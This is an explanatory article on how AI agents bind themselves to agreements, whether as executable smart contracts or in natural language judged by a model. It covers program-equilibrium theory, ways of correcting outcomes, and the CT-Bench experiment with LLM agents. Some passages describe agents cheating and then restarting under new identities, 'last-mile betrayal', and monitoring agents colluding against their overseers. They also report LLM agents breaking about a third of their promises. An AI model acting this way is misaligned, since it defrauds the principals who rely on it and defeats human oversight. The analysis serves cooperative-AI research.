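# Agreements between AI agents in executable code and in natural language: how each fails and who can correct it

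## What it means for AI agents to bind themselves

An AI agent is software, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with some independence. It can look for a supplier, negotiate a price and pay. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it to work. When agents with different principals trade, each principal gains if both sides keep the agreement, but either may gain more by waiting for the other side to perform and then failing to do its own part.

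The agents can try to rule this out with an agreement. They can write its terms as a program that executes automatically, or in ordinary language that somebody must later interpret and enforce. The two forms fail in different ways, and people have different means of correcting the results.

### Why agents need commitments

Suppose agent A wants to buy 100 hours of computing from agent B for $1,000. If A pays first, B has no further reason, within this one deal, to run the machines. If B delivers the results first, A has no further reason to pay. Defection means breaking an agreement, or refusing to cooperate, for one's own gain. An agent that expects defection may turn down a deal that would have left both principals better off.

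A and B lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls the inability to make such promises a key reason why rational actors sometimes fail to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists commitment among the main capabilities that cooperation requires. Machine agents will often act on behalf of particular humans, as the paper also points out, so those humans lose when a promise fails.

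Reputation does much to keep people and firms to their agreements, since a supplier that cheats loses later customers. The threat weakens when a cheat can come back under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem on the early internet and found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers, including honest ones, "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players who already have a good name.

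Software agents sharpen the difficulty, because a principal can shut one down and start the same model again under another name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice that such an agent faces. Its reputation has a score and a maturity, meaning the depth of the record behind the score. Together they determine *v*, the value of the business that customers entrust to it in one period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of *v* and spends *c* on doing the work well. A cheating agent takes a share *θ* of *v* and then pays *κ* to re-establish itself. Leaving deposits aside, cheating beats honesty in that period by

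(*θ* − *f*)*v* − *κ* + *c*.

Suppose an agent holds $10,000 of customers' business and charges a 5 per cent fee, but could cheat and keep 60 per cent of the money. If good work costs it $100 and starting again under a new name costs $500, cheating now earns it $5,100 more than doing the work. It also loses the future income that its old name would have earned, but this loss is smaller if a new name can win customers quickly. A better reputation brings the agent more business (a higher *v*), which increases both the value of keeping its name and the gain from cheating. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the term "last-mile betrayal" for an agent that builds up trust and defects when the stakes are highest.

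*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that reputation becomes a valuable asset and the risk of losing future earnings gives agents a reason to be reliable. This is the same mechanism, tied to a more lasting identity. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most agent systems do not yet meet even the first condition, because they treat each interaction as new and keep no record of past conduct.

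One remedy is to link the agent to someone who cannot be restarted. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to legal identities, much as number plates link cars to drivers. The identity could stay private unless a dispute required disclosing it. Another remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a deposit reduces the temptation to cheat but makes honest work more expensive because it ties up money. A deposit also needs its own terms, since someone or something must determine when the agent has cheated.

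### Coded, language and hybrid agreements

A coded agreement is a program that carries out the agreement's terms without further consent from the parties. If agent A pays $1,000 into such a program, agent B can read the code beforehand and confirm that A cannot withhold the money once the conditions for payment are met. A's commitment is credible because A has given up control of the money.

A language agreement is written in ordinary language, and a party, judge or model must interpret it before it has effect. The interpreter may be a judge model, a language model that decides what the agreement means or whether the parties kept it. Such an agreement binds only as far as somebody follows or enforces it. AI agents add a further weakness because, as Reid and colleagues observe, a principal may sincerely promise fair dealing, but whether that promise holds depends on how the agent interprets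 its instructions at the time.

A hybrid agreement has a program, a text, and a rule for what happens when the two differ. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, sorts legally binding agreements that use programs in a similar way. *Law Commission’s Work on Smart Legal Contracts* (Arya, 2021) describes three forms: a contract in words that a program carries out, a contract written wholly in code, and a contract that puts some obligations in words and others in code. Arya also explains that code leaves room for dispute because a computer executes instructions without interpreting them, so what a line of code means to the parties can differ from what it does when it runs. An exploit takes advantage of that difference by using a program in a way that its code allows but its makers did not intend, usually to take assets.

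Smart contracts are older than blockchains. Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". Szabo hoped that such protocols would reduce fraud and the need for trusted intermediaries. In one example, a car is bought on credit, and its digital keys pass back to the bank if the owner misses payments. Szabo recognized that this scheme needs exceptions, since the program should not disable the car while it is travelling at 75 mph on a freeway.

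Ian Grigg and Gary Howland started from the document instead. They developed the Ricardian contract for a payment system called Ricardo, and it has been in use since 1996. Grigg's *The Ricardian Contract* describes a single text that the issuer of a bond or currency signs digitally and that both people and programs can read. Every payment record contains a hash, a short code calculated from the text, to identify it. Editing the text changes the hash, so neither side can alter the terms later without detection. A case involving such contracts, DigiGold v. Systemics, went to the Supreme Court of Anguilla in 2001 and then to the American Arbitration Association. By Grigg's anecdotal account, referring to the document was enough to resolve each claim.

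In a later essay, *On the intersection of Ricardian and Smart Contracts* (2015), Grigg argued that smart contracts and Ricardian contracts complement each other, because code can carry out an agreement while text records what it means. A crowdfunding program can return everyone's money if a project misses its funding target, but the text has to state what the project is and what backers may do if it never delivers. Grigg added that the legal contract is the agreement between the parties, not the code or the text, and that a court decides what they agreed if there is a dispute.

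### How a program holds money on a blockchain

Most important coded agreements now run on blockchains. A blockchain is a record of who holds what that a network of computers keeps without a central authority. *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* contrasts it with paper records in a city hall, because every computer that runs the software has its own copy. People change the record by sending transactions to the network. Validators, who operate some of these computers, help decide which transactions the blockchain accepts.

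In current usage, a smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds or moves assets when its conditions are satisfied. According to the *Internet Policy Review* entry *Smart contracts*, the program takes inputs from transactions, processes them by a deterministic rule, and either changes its stored data or produces a new transaction. Because a deterministic rule always gives the same result for the same inputs, every computer on the network can run the program and compare its answer with the others'.

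The program can read the ledger, but it cannot observe B's machines. For that it needs an oracle, a source that supplies a program with facts about the outside world, such as a price or a delivery. Chan and colleagues regard this as the main practical limit on smart contracts for agents. An agreement that depends on the physical condition of a building, for example, cannot run as code without a reliable digital source for that condition.

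A program is hard to change after its release because if an operator edits one copy, the rest of the network rejects that copy's results. Designers can build in a way to intervene, such as a key that lets its holder pause the program or send users to a new version. Some projects give this power to an emergency council, a small group that can pause or change code at short notice. Without such a key, a last resort is a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's rules that operators must adopt to stay on the same chain. Most operators of the Ethereum blockchain adopted one in 2016 to recover money taken in an exploit of The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program.

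### Five steps, and one purchase in two forms

Every agreement, in code or in words, passes through five steps: the parties write the terms, someone or something determines the facts, someone or something decides whether a term applies to those facts, the agreed consequence takes place, and somebody may correct the result if it is wrong. An agreement can fail at any of these steps, even if it is strong at others.

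The computing purchase shows how. B is to supply ten hours a day for ten days. It delivers 50 hours in the first five. On day six an outage stops its machines, and they do not come back before the ten days are over. As a coded agreement, the purchase might look like this:

```
at signing:     A pays $1,000 into the program
after day 10:   hours = oracle's report of hours delivered
                if hours >= 100:   send $1,000 to B
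                otherwise:         send $1,000 back to A
```

In natural language, the agreement might read: "A pays B $1,000 in advance, and B supplies 100 hours of computing within ten days. If an interruption outside B's reasonable control prevents this, B refunds a fair part of the price."

| Step | Coded agreement | Language agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the terms | The agents write one test with two outcomes. No line mentions outages. | The agents mention interruptions but leave "reasonable control" and "a fair part" open. |
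| Finding the facts | The oracle reports 50 hours, and the program uses that number whether or not it is right. | A and B each produce records, which may conflict. |
| Deciding whether a term applies | 50 is less than 100, so the refund line applies. The cause of the outage is irrelevant. | Someone must judge whether B could have prevented the outage and how much of the price is fair. |
| Carrying it out | The program returns $1,000 to A. B gets nothing for 50 hours of work. | B still has the $1,000. Nothing moves until B pays or somebody makes it pay. |
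| Correcting the result | B must persuade A to pay for the 50 hours, or find someone with power over A or its principal. | A must persuade B to refund, or find someone with power over B or its principal. |

Whether the program's result is unjust depends on how useful the 50 hours were to A, which the code doesn't record. If A was running a simulation that saved nothing until the end, the hours are worthless to A and a full refund looks right. If A has 50 hours of usable results, it has received $500 of computing for free. A more careful programmer could have the program pay B $10 for each hour delivered, which splits the money evenly. That rule works if the results are usable but is harsh on A if the simulation was ruined. The programmer could add a line to distinguish those cases, but would then need another for a seller that stages an outage to serve a better-paying customer.

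Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every possible situation. Both versions of the purchase are incomplete. In a situation the contract doesn't cover, the program runs whichever line its test selects, while the text version leaves the decision to an interpreter. The interpreter may be slow, mistaken or biased, but can at least ask what happened to the simulation.

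A and B may disagree even about what "hour" means. B may count any hour in which it reserved a machine for A, while A counts only hours in which the machine did useful work. Reid and colleagues warn that agents from different organisations can share a data format but attach different meanings to a field such as "deadline", and each then acts on its own reading without any visible error. Writing the agreement in code does not remove the ambiguity, because somebody must still choose what the oracle counts.

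A hybrid could keep A's money in a program and let a person or a judge model decide the split. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents' jobs, already gives a similar role to an evaluator, who releases or refunds the payment. The seller then no longer holds the buyer's money during a dispute, but both sides depend on the evaluator.

### What counts as correction

Correction means stopping, reversing or compensating for an outcome that the people affected judge to be wrong. An outcome can be wrong in this sense even when nothing malfunctioned. In the example, the program ran exactly as written, but B's principal may still have a fair complaint. Five questions help compare different means of correction.

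A can always send B $500 voluntarily. Whether anyone else can correct the outcome depends on whether the program has an administrator, whether the parties named an arbitrator, and whether a court can identify the agents' principals. If an agent used a throwaway name, there may be nobody to sue.

A pause helps only while the money is still in the program. Reid and colleagues recommend cancellation periods and named arbitrators for high-value deals, but caution that these work "only at human speed". Agents can make and carry out many more deals while a person reads the first complaint.

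How much the losers recover depends on whether the harm can be reversed. Banks can void a fraudulent payment, but, as Chan and colleagues note, nobody can undo a physical injury, so compensation has to take the place of reversal. In the computing purchase, a court could award B $500 but could not give A back the days it lost.

A voluntary refund requires the consent of only the party giving it, and a court order requires neither party's consent. A hard fork requires a large part of a network to adopt new rules, including many people with no stake in the dispute. Those who would have to reverse transactions may also resist. Chan and colleagues give the example of online merchants, who find it hard to predict demand if buyers can undo orders at unpredictable rates.

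An administrator who can return money to a wronged buyer can also take it from an honest seller, and so can a thief who obtains the administrator's key. Easy reversal can also make people careless. Chan and colleagues argue that if somebody else bears the cost of undoing mistakes, developers have less reason to build good oversight into their agents and users have less reason to watch them. They suggest treating reversal like insurance, with premiums or deductibles, so that a principal whose agent's actions often need reversing pays part of the cost.

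## What theory predicts about fixed and flexible agreements

Game theorists studied agreements between programs long before blockchains existed. Their main result is that two self-interested agents can cooperate if each can check, before acting, a program that determines what the other will do. This favours fixed terms. Work by economists and lawyers on ordinary contracts mostly favours leaving some terms open, because nobody can write down in advance everything an agreement should cover.

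### Programs that cooperate only with a match

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, use these payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Each agent gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own.

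Now suppose each principal submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before acting. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved that two copies of it form an equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in earlier work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998). Its payoffs against two simpler programs show why it works:

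| | B matches | B always cooperates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matches | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A always cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A always defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both submit the matching program, each gets 2. If A switches to anything else, the texts differ, so B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, since neither side can gain by switching alone.

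The matching program is fragile in practice because two firms could write the same rule with different variable names, and their programs would then defect against each other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a sturdier program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It looks for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it.

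Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate when the length limit is large enough, even though each is waiting for a proof that the other cooperates. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. "Both programs cooperate" is such a statement, because if a short enough proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and cooperate.

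Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, a program in the chain of simulations eventually cooperates outright, and all the programs before it copy that choice. An opponent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 the rest of the time, or 1 + 2ε on average. With the payoffs above, this is less than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half.

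Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its threat point, the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In this game the threat point is 1. The outcome (2, 2) qualifies, but so does an agreement under which A always cooperates and B cooperates half the time. A then averages 1 and B averages 2.5, so B gets the whole gain from the agreement. The theorem does not determine whether agents will reach a fair agreement or a lopsided one.

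All these programs need to read their opponents in full. An AI agent usually cannot inspect its counterpart's weights, the numbers that determine how a language model behaves, and may know only which company made the model. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about which program it faces. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, the original dilemma returns. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs spread through a population.

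A smart contract partly avoids the problem of opaque agents, because A does not need to read B's weights if it can read the program that holds B's money. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) point out in *Game theory on the blockchain* that anyone can inspect the state of every contract on a blockchain such as Ethereum.

### Payments that change the incentives

Agents can also change the payoffs while remaining free to choose. Suppose A and B each put down a deposit and agree that if only one of them defects, the defector pays the other 1.5. A program enforces the payment.

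| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation now pays more whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 has this effect, and if both cooperate no money moves.

The payment can depend on earnings instead of actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agents that commit in advance to give each other a share of whatever they earn. In this game the share must be more than a third, so that an agent that defects against a cooperator keeps less than 2 of the 3 it earns and does better by cooperating. Willis and colleagues argue that contracts over actions are burdensome because they may need a term for every combination of actions in every state. Sharing earnings takes only one decision before play begins, but the program must be able to observe what each agent earned.

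Both sides generally have to accept the terms. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Such promises can work in other games. For example, if A earns 1 by staying idle and nothing by doing a job worth 10 to B, B can commit to pay 5 for the job. A then does it, and both end up with 5.

*CoopEval* covers several of these mechanisms with one theorem. The theorem applies to any game with simultaneous choices in which some combination of actions gives every player a strictly higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium does. If the players can sign a payment contract, an equilibrium exists that gives them those higher payoffs. The same holds if they can delegate to a mediator, a third party that announces its plan in advance and acts for whoever delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator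 could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. The theorem also covers repeated play and detailed reputation records, if another round is likely enough.

The theorem does not exclude bad equilibria, such as universal defection. If A expects B to reject every contract and defect, A gains nothing by accepting one, and the same is true for B. The payment of 1.5 makes cooperation the better choice only after both agents have signed. The theorem also treats contracts, mediators and the other mechanisms as equally capable of supporting cooperation, but the paper's experiments with language models found large differences between these mechanisms.

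### The dangers of commitment

In these games, A and B use commitment to reach an outcome that both prefer. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the ability to commit "dual-use", because a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Ransomware, for example, works better if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment.

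Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a smart contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own future options. In one of their examples, the first player does best with a contract that commits it to causing a catastrophe for both players unless the second player picks an outcome in which the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. The contract makes this threat credible, so the second player does best to accept the loss. Without the contract, the first player would not choose catastrophe when the time came.

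In this model, deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty one. When both players can deploy contracts, the leader can also use its contract to punish the follower for choosing the wrong contract. Agents therefore have a reason to race to commit first, and Hammond and colleagues warn that racing could leave them with incompatible commitments. If A's program rejects any price above $900 and B's rejects any price below $1,000, they lose a deal that would have benefited both. If the commitments are threats, both may be carried out.

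Speed alone may not decide who goes first. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) notes that the blockchain's procedure for ordering transactions determines the order of contracts, sometimes partly by chance. Careful analysis also may not protect the slower agent. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that computing the best contract is infeasible in general, although they give a fast method for two contracts in games where every player sees all earlier moves.

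Commitment can also remove the means of correction. Hammond and colleagues observe that some commitments are credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Their example is Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Its value as a deterrent came from being automatic and hard to stop, which also left little chance of halting a mistaken launch. Even when operators can override a system, they may not do so. Two people died in 2003 when a US air-defence system, working automatically, fired on the British aircraft they were in. The system's operators had a minute in which to intervene but trusted its judgment.

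The commitment itself may be a mistake. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that misunderstands its user's preferences and commits money to a project the user does not support. They also warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of people outside the agreement, including people less able to use the same technology.

Sellers' promises to match competitors' prices are a familiar case. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, these promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller. The sellers escape their prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay higher prices. Duclaux and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work. If each agent is tempted to report the other, mutual cooperation means both keep quiet. The transparency that helps honest traders would then also help these agents collude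 against their overseers.

The operator of the commitment device may have its own interests. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) discusses maximal extractable value, the profit that those who choose the order of transactions on a blockchain can make, for example by inserting their own trade just before or after a pending one. An auctioneer can similarly add a fake bid after seeing the real ones. Sun and colleagues also point to experiments in which one learning agent came to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation, an outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

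### The case for leaving terms open

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review several decades of work on why contracts have gaps. They apply it to the design of reward functions for AI systems, but the underlying argument concerns contracts of any kind:

1. People cannot foresee every situation that matters to an agreement, and drafting terms for the situations they do foresee is costly.
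2. Some important facts cannot go into an enforceable term, because the parties cannot describe them clearly or an enforcer cannot verify them.
3. New information arrives after signing, so people who deal with a gap later may know more than those who wrote the agreement.
4. Parties may therefore do better by leaving some decisions to later negotiation or a third party than by fixing everything at the start.

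Human institutions fill many of the gaps in a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room, under a contract with no term about a vase that later appears in the way. The worker walks around the vase because the law and ordinary norms supply an implied term against breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

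Someone must have authority over whatever an agreement's terms leave open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarize work by Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988) suggesting that, when a complete contract is impossible, joint profit can be highest if ownership goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. In the computing purchase, a coded agreement gives that authority to the program, which can use only the information its terms call for.

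A term can also do harm by rewarding only what is easy to measure. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a teacher neglects creative problem-solving because her pay depends on test scores. A fixed salary may work better. If a program pays B for each hour a machine runs, B has a reason to keep machines running but little reason to check that A's results are usable.

Sklaroff's *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* applies this reasoning to agreements written only in code. Automation requires fully defined terms, and anonymity removes the business context that would help explain them. Agreements in ordinary language allow two kinds of flexibility. Parties can use a general standard without knowing everything that may happen, and they can later overlook a breach or change the arrangement informally. For example, B might forgive a payment that arrives a day late to keep a good customer.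 If a program cancels the order at midnight, B can't do that unless somebody wrote the option into the code.

Werbach and Cornell also write that smart contracts are new because they "make enforcement unavoidable", not because they make it easier (quoted in Bushansky, 2026, *Smart Contracts: Doctrinal Restoration and a Synthesized Theory of Contract Law*).

A program can also send an unexpected case to a person or a judge model, so the four-step argument does not by itself favour ordinary language. The objection to code is strongest when a program has no way to do this and moves the money anyway.

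### Replies in favour of fixed terms

Flexible terms can help a dishonest party. B could blame a staged outage on events outside its "reasonable control", and A would have to spend money proving otherwise. Bushansky argues that smart contracts can prevent this kind of opportunistic breach by carrying out both sides of an exchange at once. Bushansky also argues that they revive nineteenth-century contract law, which emphasized what the parties agreed at the outset and gave less weight to context. The argument about breach is strongest when both sides of the exchange are assets on the blockchain. It is weaker when B delivers computing over ten days, because the program can hold the payment but can't hold the computing.

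Fixed terms can also prevent hold-up, in which one party waits until the other has invested and then demands a better deal. Suppose A agrees to pay B $500 for a job. B must first spend $300 adapting its systems to A's data, and then $100 running them. After B has spent the $300, A offers only $200. If suing is too expensive, B accepts, because $200 covers the remaining $100. B loses $200 overall. If B expects this, it will not start, and both sides lose a worthwhile deal. A program that holds the $500 from the beginning prevents this, because A can no longer threaten to withhold the money.

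Richard Holden and Anup Malani have argued that blockchains could help solve the hold-up problem by letting parties commit not to renegotiate. The commitment becomes a disadvantage when both parties later have good reason to change the terms. It can also fail if they can make a side deal outside the program.

AI might weaken the case for open terms by making detailed terms easier to draft. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports economists' speculation that agents could sharply reduce the cost of making tailored agreements. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) notes that agents can make a breakdown less likely by adding terms for more contingencies, which they can do in natural-language agreements as well as in programs.

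*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) uses a model by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry that separates the cost of writing distinctions into a contract from the cost of proving afterwards what happened. If a contract has ten grades of performance, an eleventh must be distinguished from all ten, so the drafting burden grows roughly with the square of the number of grades. Each new grade also improves fewer decisions. Even a tiny drafting cost therefore makes some vagueness worthwhile. The cost of proof does not have this effect, because the parties pay it only for actions that occur.

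Rinehart infers that cheaper drafting should lead to more complete contracts, but doubts that AI can specify every contingency or always produce the evidence needed to enforce the terms. If even a tiny drafting cost leaves gaps, as it does in the model, cheaper drafting will shrink them but not close them. AI may also make interpretation cheaper, which would help flexible agreements.

Code is also open to some interpretation. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argues in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* that a program's meaning depends on agreement among the people who run it. If most operators of a blockchain adopt new rules, the same code can produce a different result. This ambiguity rarely affects an ordinary payment, because the operators' software runs the code the same way. It matters when a result is so unwelcome that the operators consider changing the rules.

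### An illustration of when the better form changes

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a wrong result in the computing purchase costs the wronged party $500, and the program gives a wrong result in every unforeseen case but no others. If unforeseen cases arise with probability *p*, the coded agreement has an expected loss of 500*p* dollars.

Under the language agreement, an interpreter decides every unforeseen case. Some ordinary deals also end in a dispute because a party exploits the vague wording. Let *d* be the share of ordinary deals that do, *k* the cost of deciding a dispute, *e* the interpreter's error rate and *L* the loss from a wrong result. The expected costs per deal are

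coded agreement: *pL*

language agreement: [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*] × (*k* + *eL*).

Suppose a judge model costs $50 per dispute and errs 10 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of ordinary deals lead to disputes. Each dispute then costs $100 on average, including the expected cost of error. The two forms cost the same when *p* is 1 in 81, or about 1.2 per cent. If unforeseen cases are more common than that, the language agreement is better. Changing the interpreter or the stakes moves this point a long way:

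| Interpreter | Loss from a wrong result | Cost per dispute | Error rate | Ordinary deals disputed | Language is better when unforeseen cases exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge model | $500 | $50 | 10% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Human arbitrator | $500 | $400 | 10% | 5% | 31% |
| Judge model that a party can manipulate | $500 | $5 | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Human arbitrator, larger deal | $50,000 | $400 | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |

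For small, routine deals, a human arbitrator is usually too expensive, so the program does better. For large deals, the arbitrator's fee is small compared with the loss from a wrong result. A cheap judge model could make flexible terms practical for small deals, unless a party can easily manipulate it.

Better drafting favours the program. If unforeseen cases fall from 5 per cent of deals to 1 per cent, the program becomes the better choice even against the careful judge model. If no dishonest party exploited the vague wording, *d* would be zero and *p* would not affect the comparison. The language agreement would then be better whenever deciding a dispute, including the risk of error, cost less than a wrong result.

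### What the models take for granted

The calculations above assume that the program receives correct facts. Suppose instead that an oracle misreports each agent's action with probability *q*, independently of the other report. In the prisoner's dilemma with an enforced payment *t*, an agent that defects against a cooperator then pays only *t*(1 − 2*q*) on average, because the oracle sometimes reports its defection as cooperation and may even report the other agent as the defector. Cooperating is better only if *t* exceeds 1/(1 − 2*q*). With an error rate of 10 per cent, the payment must exceed 1.25. Even when both agents cooperate, one pays the other by mistake in 18 per cent of deals. Agents can also cause errors deliberately, and Sun and colleagues expect some to misreport what they know when a contract depends on it.

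The models also assume that programs work as intended. Tennenholtz deals with faulty programs by assigning a very bad payoff to any player who submits one and a very good payoff to everyone else. This covers programs that cannot run properly, but not valid programs with unnoticed flaws. In the illustration, a 1 in 200 chance that an exploit takes the whole $1,000 adds $5 to the expected cost of each coded deal. That cancels the program's advantage over the careful judge model, even if unforeseen cases never arise.

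An agent may also show one program and run another. Cryptographic proofs can establish which program ran, but Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that these proofs made a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, run 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems relied instead on monitoring and penalties, which work poorly when an agent can gain more from a single breach than it loses to the penalty.

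A flexible agreement needs an honest interpreter, and a mediator needs to follow its announced plan. Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator who vouches for private information could take a bribe to misreport it, because no single agent would have the evidence to expose the lie. In the computing purchase, a party could gain by paying the interpreter any bribe smaller than the $500 in dispute. An interpreter that decides thousands of such cases has a reputation to protect, but parties could also gain more by corrupting it.

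## Experiments with agreements that are enforced on the agents

Several experiments with language-model agents test parts of this theory by having software enforce whatever the agents agree to or submit. One of them, CT-Bench, compares coded agreements with natural-language ones. On boards where each agent needed the other, agents did better with coded contracts than with no contract, and worse with natural-language contracts than with none.

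### The game in CT-Bench

In July 2026, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues introduced CT-Bench in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of the same model play as Red and Blue on a four-by-four board. Both start in the top-left corner and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those corners are green, and the other 14 squares are half red and half blue. To step onto a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips.

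A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left. The shortest route takes six moves, so a player that takes it using only its own chips keeps ten of its 16 and scores 70. A player that doesn't reach the goal scores nothing. The prompt contains instructions for each agent to be selfish and to cooperate only if that agent will benefit. It also includes a best route for each player, so the game tests bargaining more than route-finding.

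There are 80 boards, of three types:

- On 20 independent boards, both players can finish with their own chips.
- On 20 mutually dependent boards, neither player can finish alone, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version of the game, players promise to pay for some of each other's later moves instead of swapping chips directly. A player can later refuse to pay. Refusing saves a chip worth 5 points, but it can make the other player lose its entire score. Without a contract, agents broke 32 per cent of these promises on average.

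### A contract as data and a contract as conversation

Contracts make some of these promises binding. The agents have up to eight turns to negotiate a contract before anyone moves. If they fail to agree, they play without one.

To make a coded trading contract, the agents first discuss in ordinary language which squares each will provide chips for. A language model, Qwen-3-235B, then turns the discussion into structured data that lists each square, the colour of the chip, who gives it and who receives it. Both agents see the list and must accept it. Software then transfers the chip whenever a player steps onto a listed square. A giver that has run out of the right chips scores zero for the whole game.

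A language contract starts with the same kind of discussion, but the whole conversation serves as the contract and nobody turns it into a list. On each turn, a judge model, Qwen-3-235B, rereads the conversation and decides whether the proposed move falls under the agreement. If it does, software transfers the chip. Otherwise, the player must supply the chip itself or rely on an ordinary promise.

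The benchmark also has a coded points contract, which covers results instead of moves. Each player can promise the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, and software deducts them at the end.

An agent cannot simply refuse to honour either kind of trading contract, so the two kinds differ mainly in how they record their terms. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of using code instead of natural language, because both agents confirm the coded contract as a short list they can consult throughout the game, whereas they never confirm a final text of the language contract. A written summary that both had accepted might have worked better than a transcript.

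In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red first offered Blue a red chip for a blue square. Blue pointed out the mismatch, but then asked for a red chip for the green goal and noticed its own error only in its next message. The agents then settled on terms for six chips. A judge model working from such a conversation has to distinguish the final terms from the abandoned offers.

### Why language contracts did worse

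On the mutually dependent boards, both players reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with coded trading contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent with natural-language contracts.

The effect varied a great deal between models. This table shows how often both players finished across all 80 boards, including those where neither needed help:

| Model | Promises broken without a contract | No contract | Language contract | Coded trading contract |
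|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4.5 | 1% | 82% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% | 95% | 62% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% | 55% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 44% | 65% | 80% |
| Llama Scout | 53% | 71% | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 26% | 29% | 68% |
| Average | 32% | 60% | 57% | 79% |

Coded contracts greatly helped the three models that did worst on their own and made little difference to the others. Language contracts helped GPT-4.1 and the larger Qwen model but hurt Haiku-4.5 and Llama Maverick, which had cooperated well without any contract.

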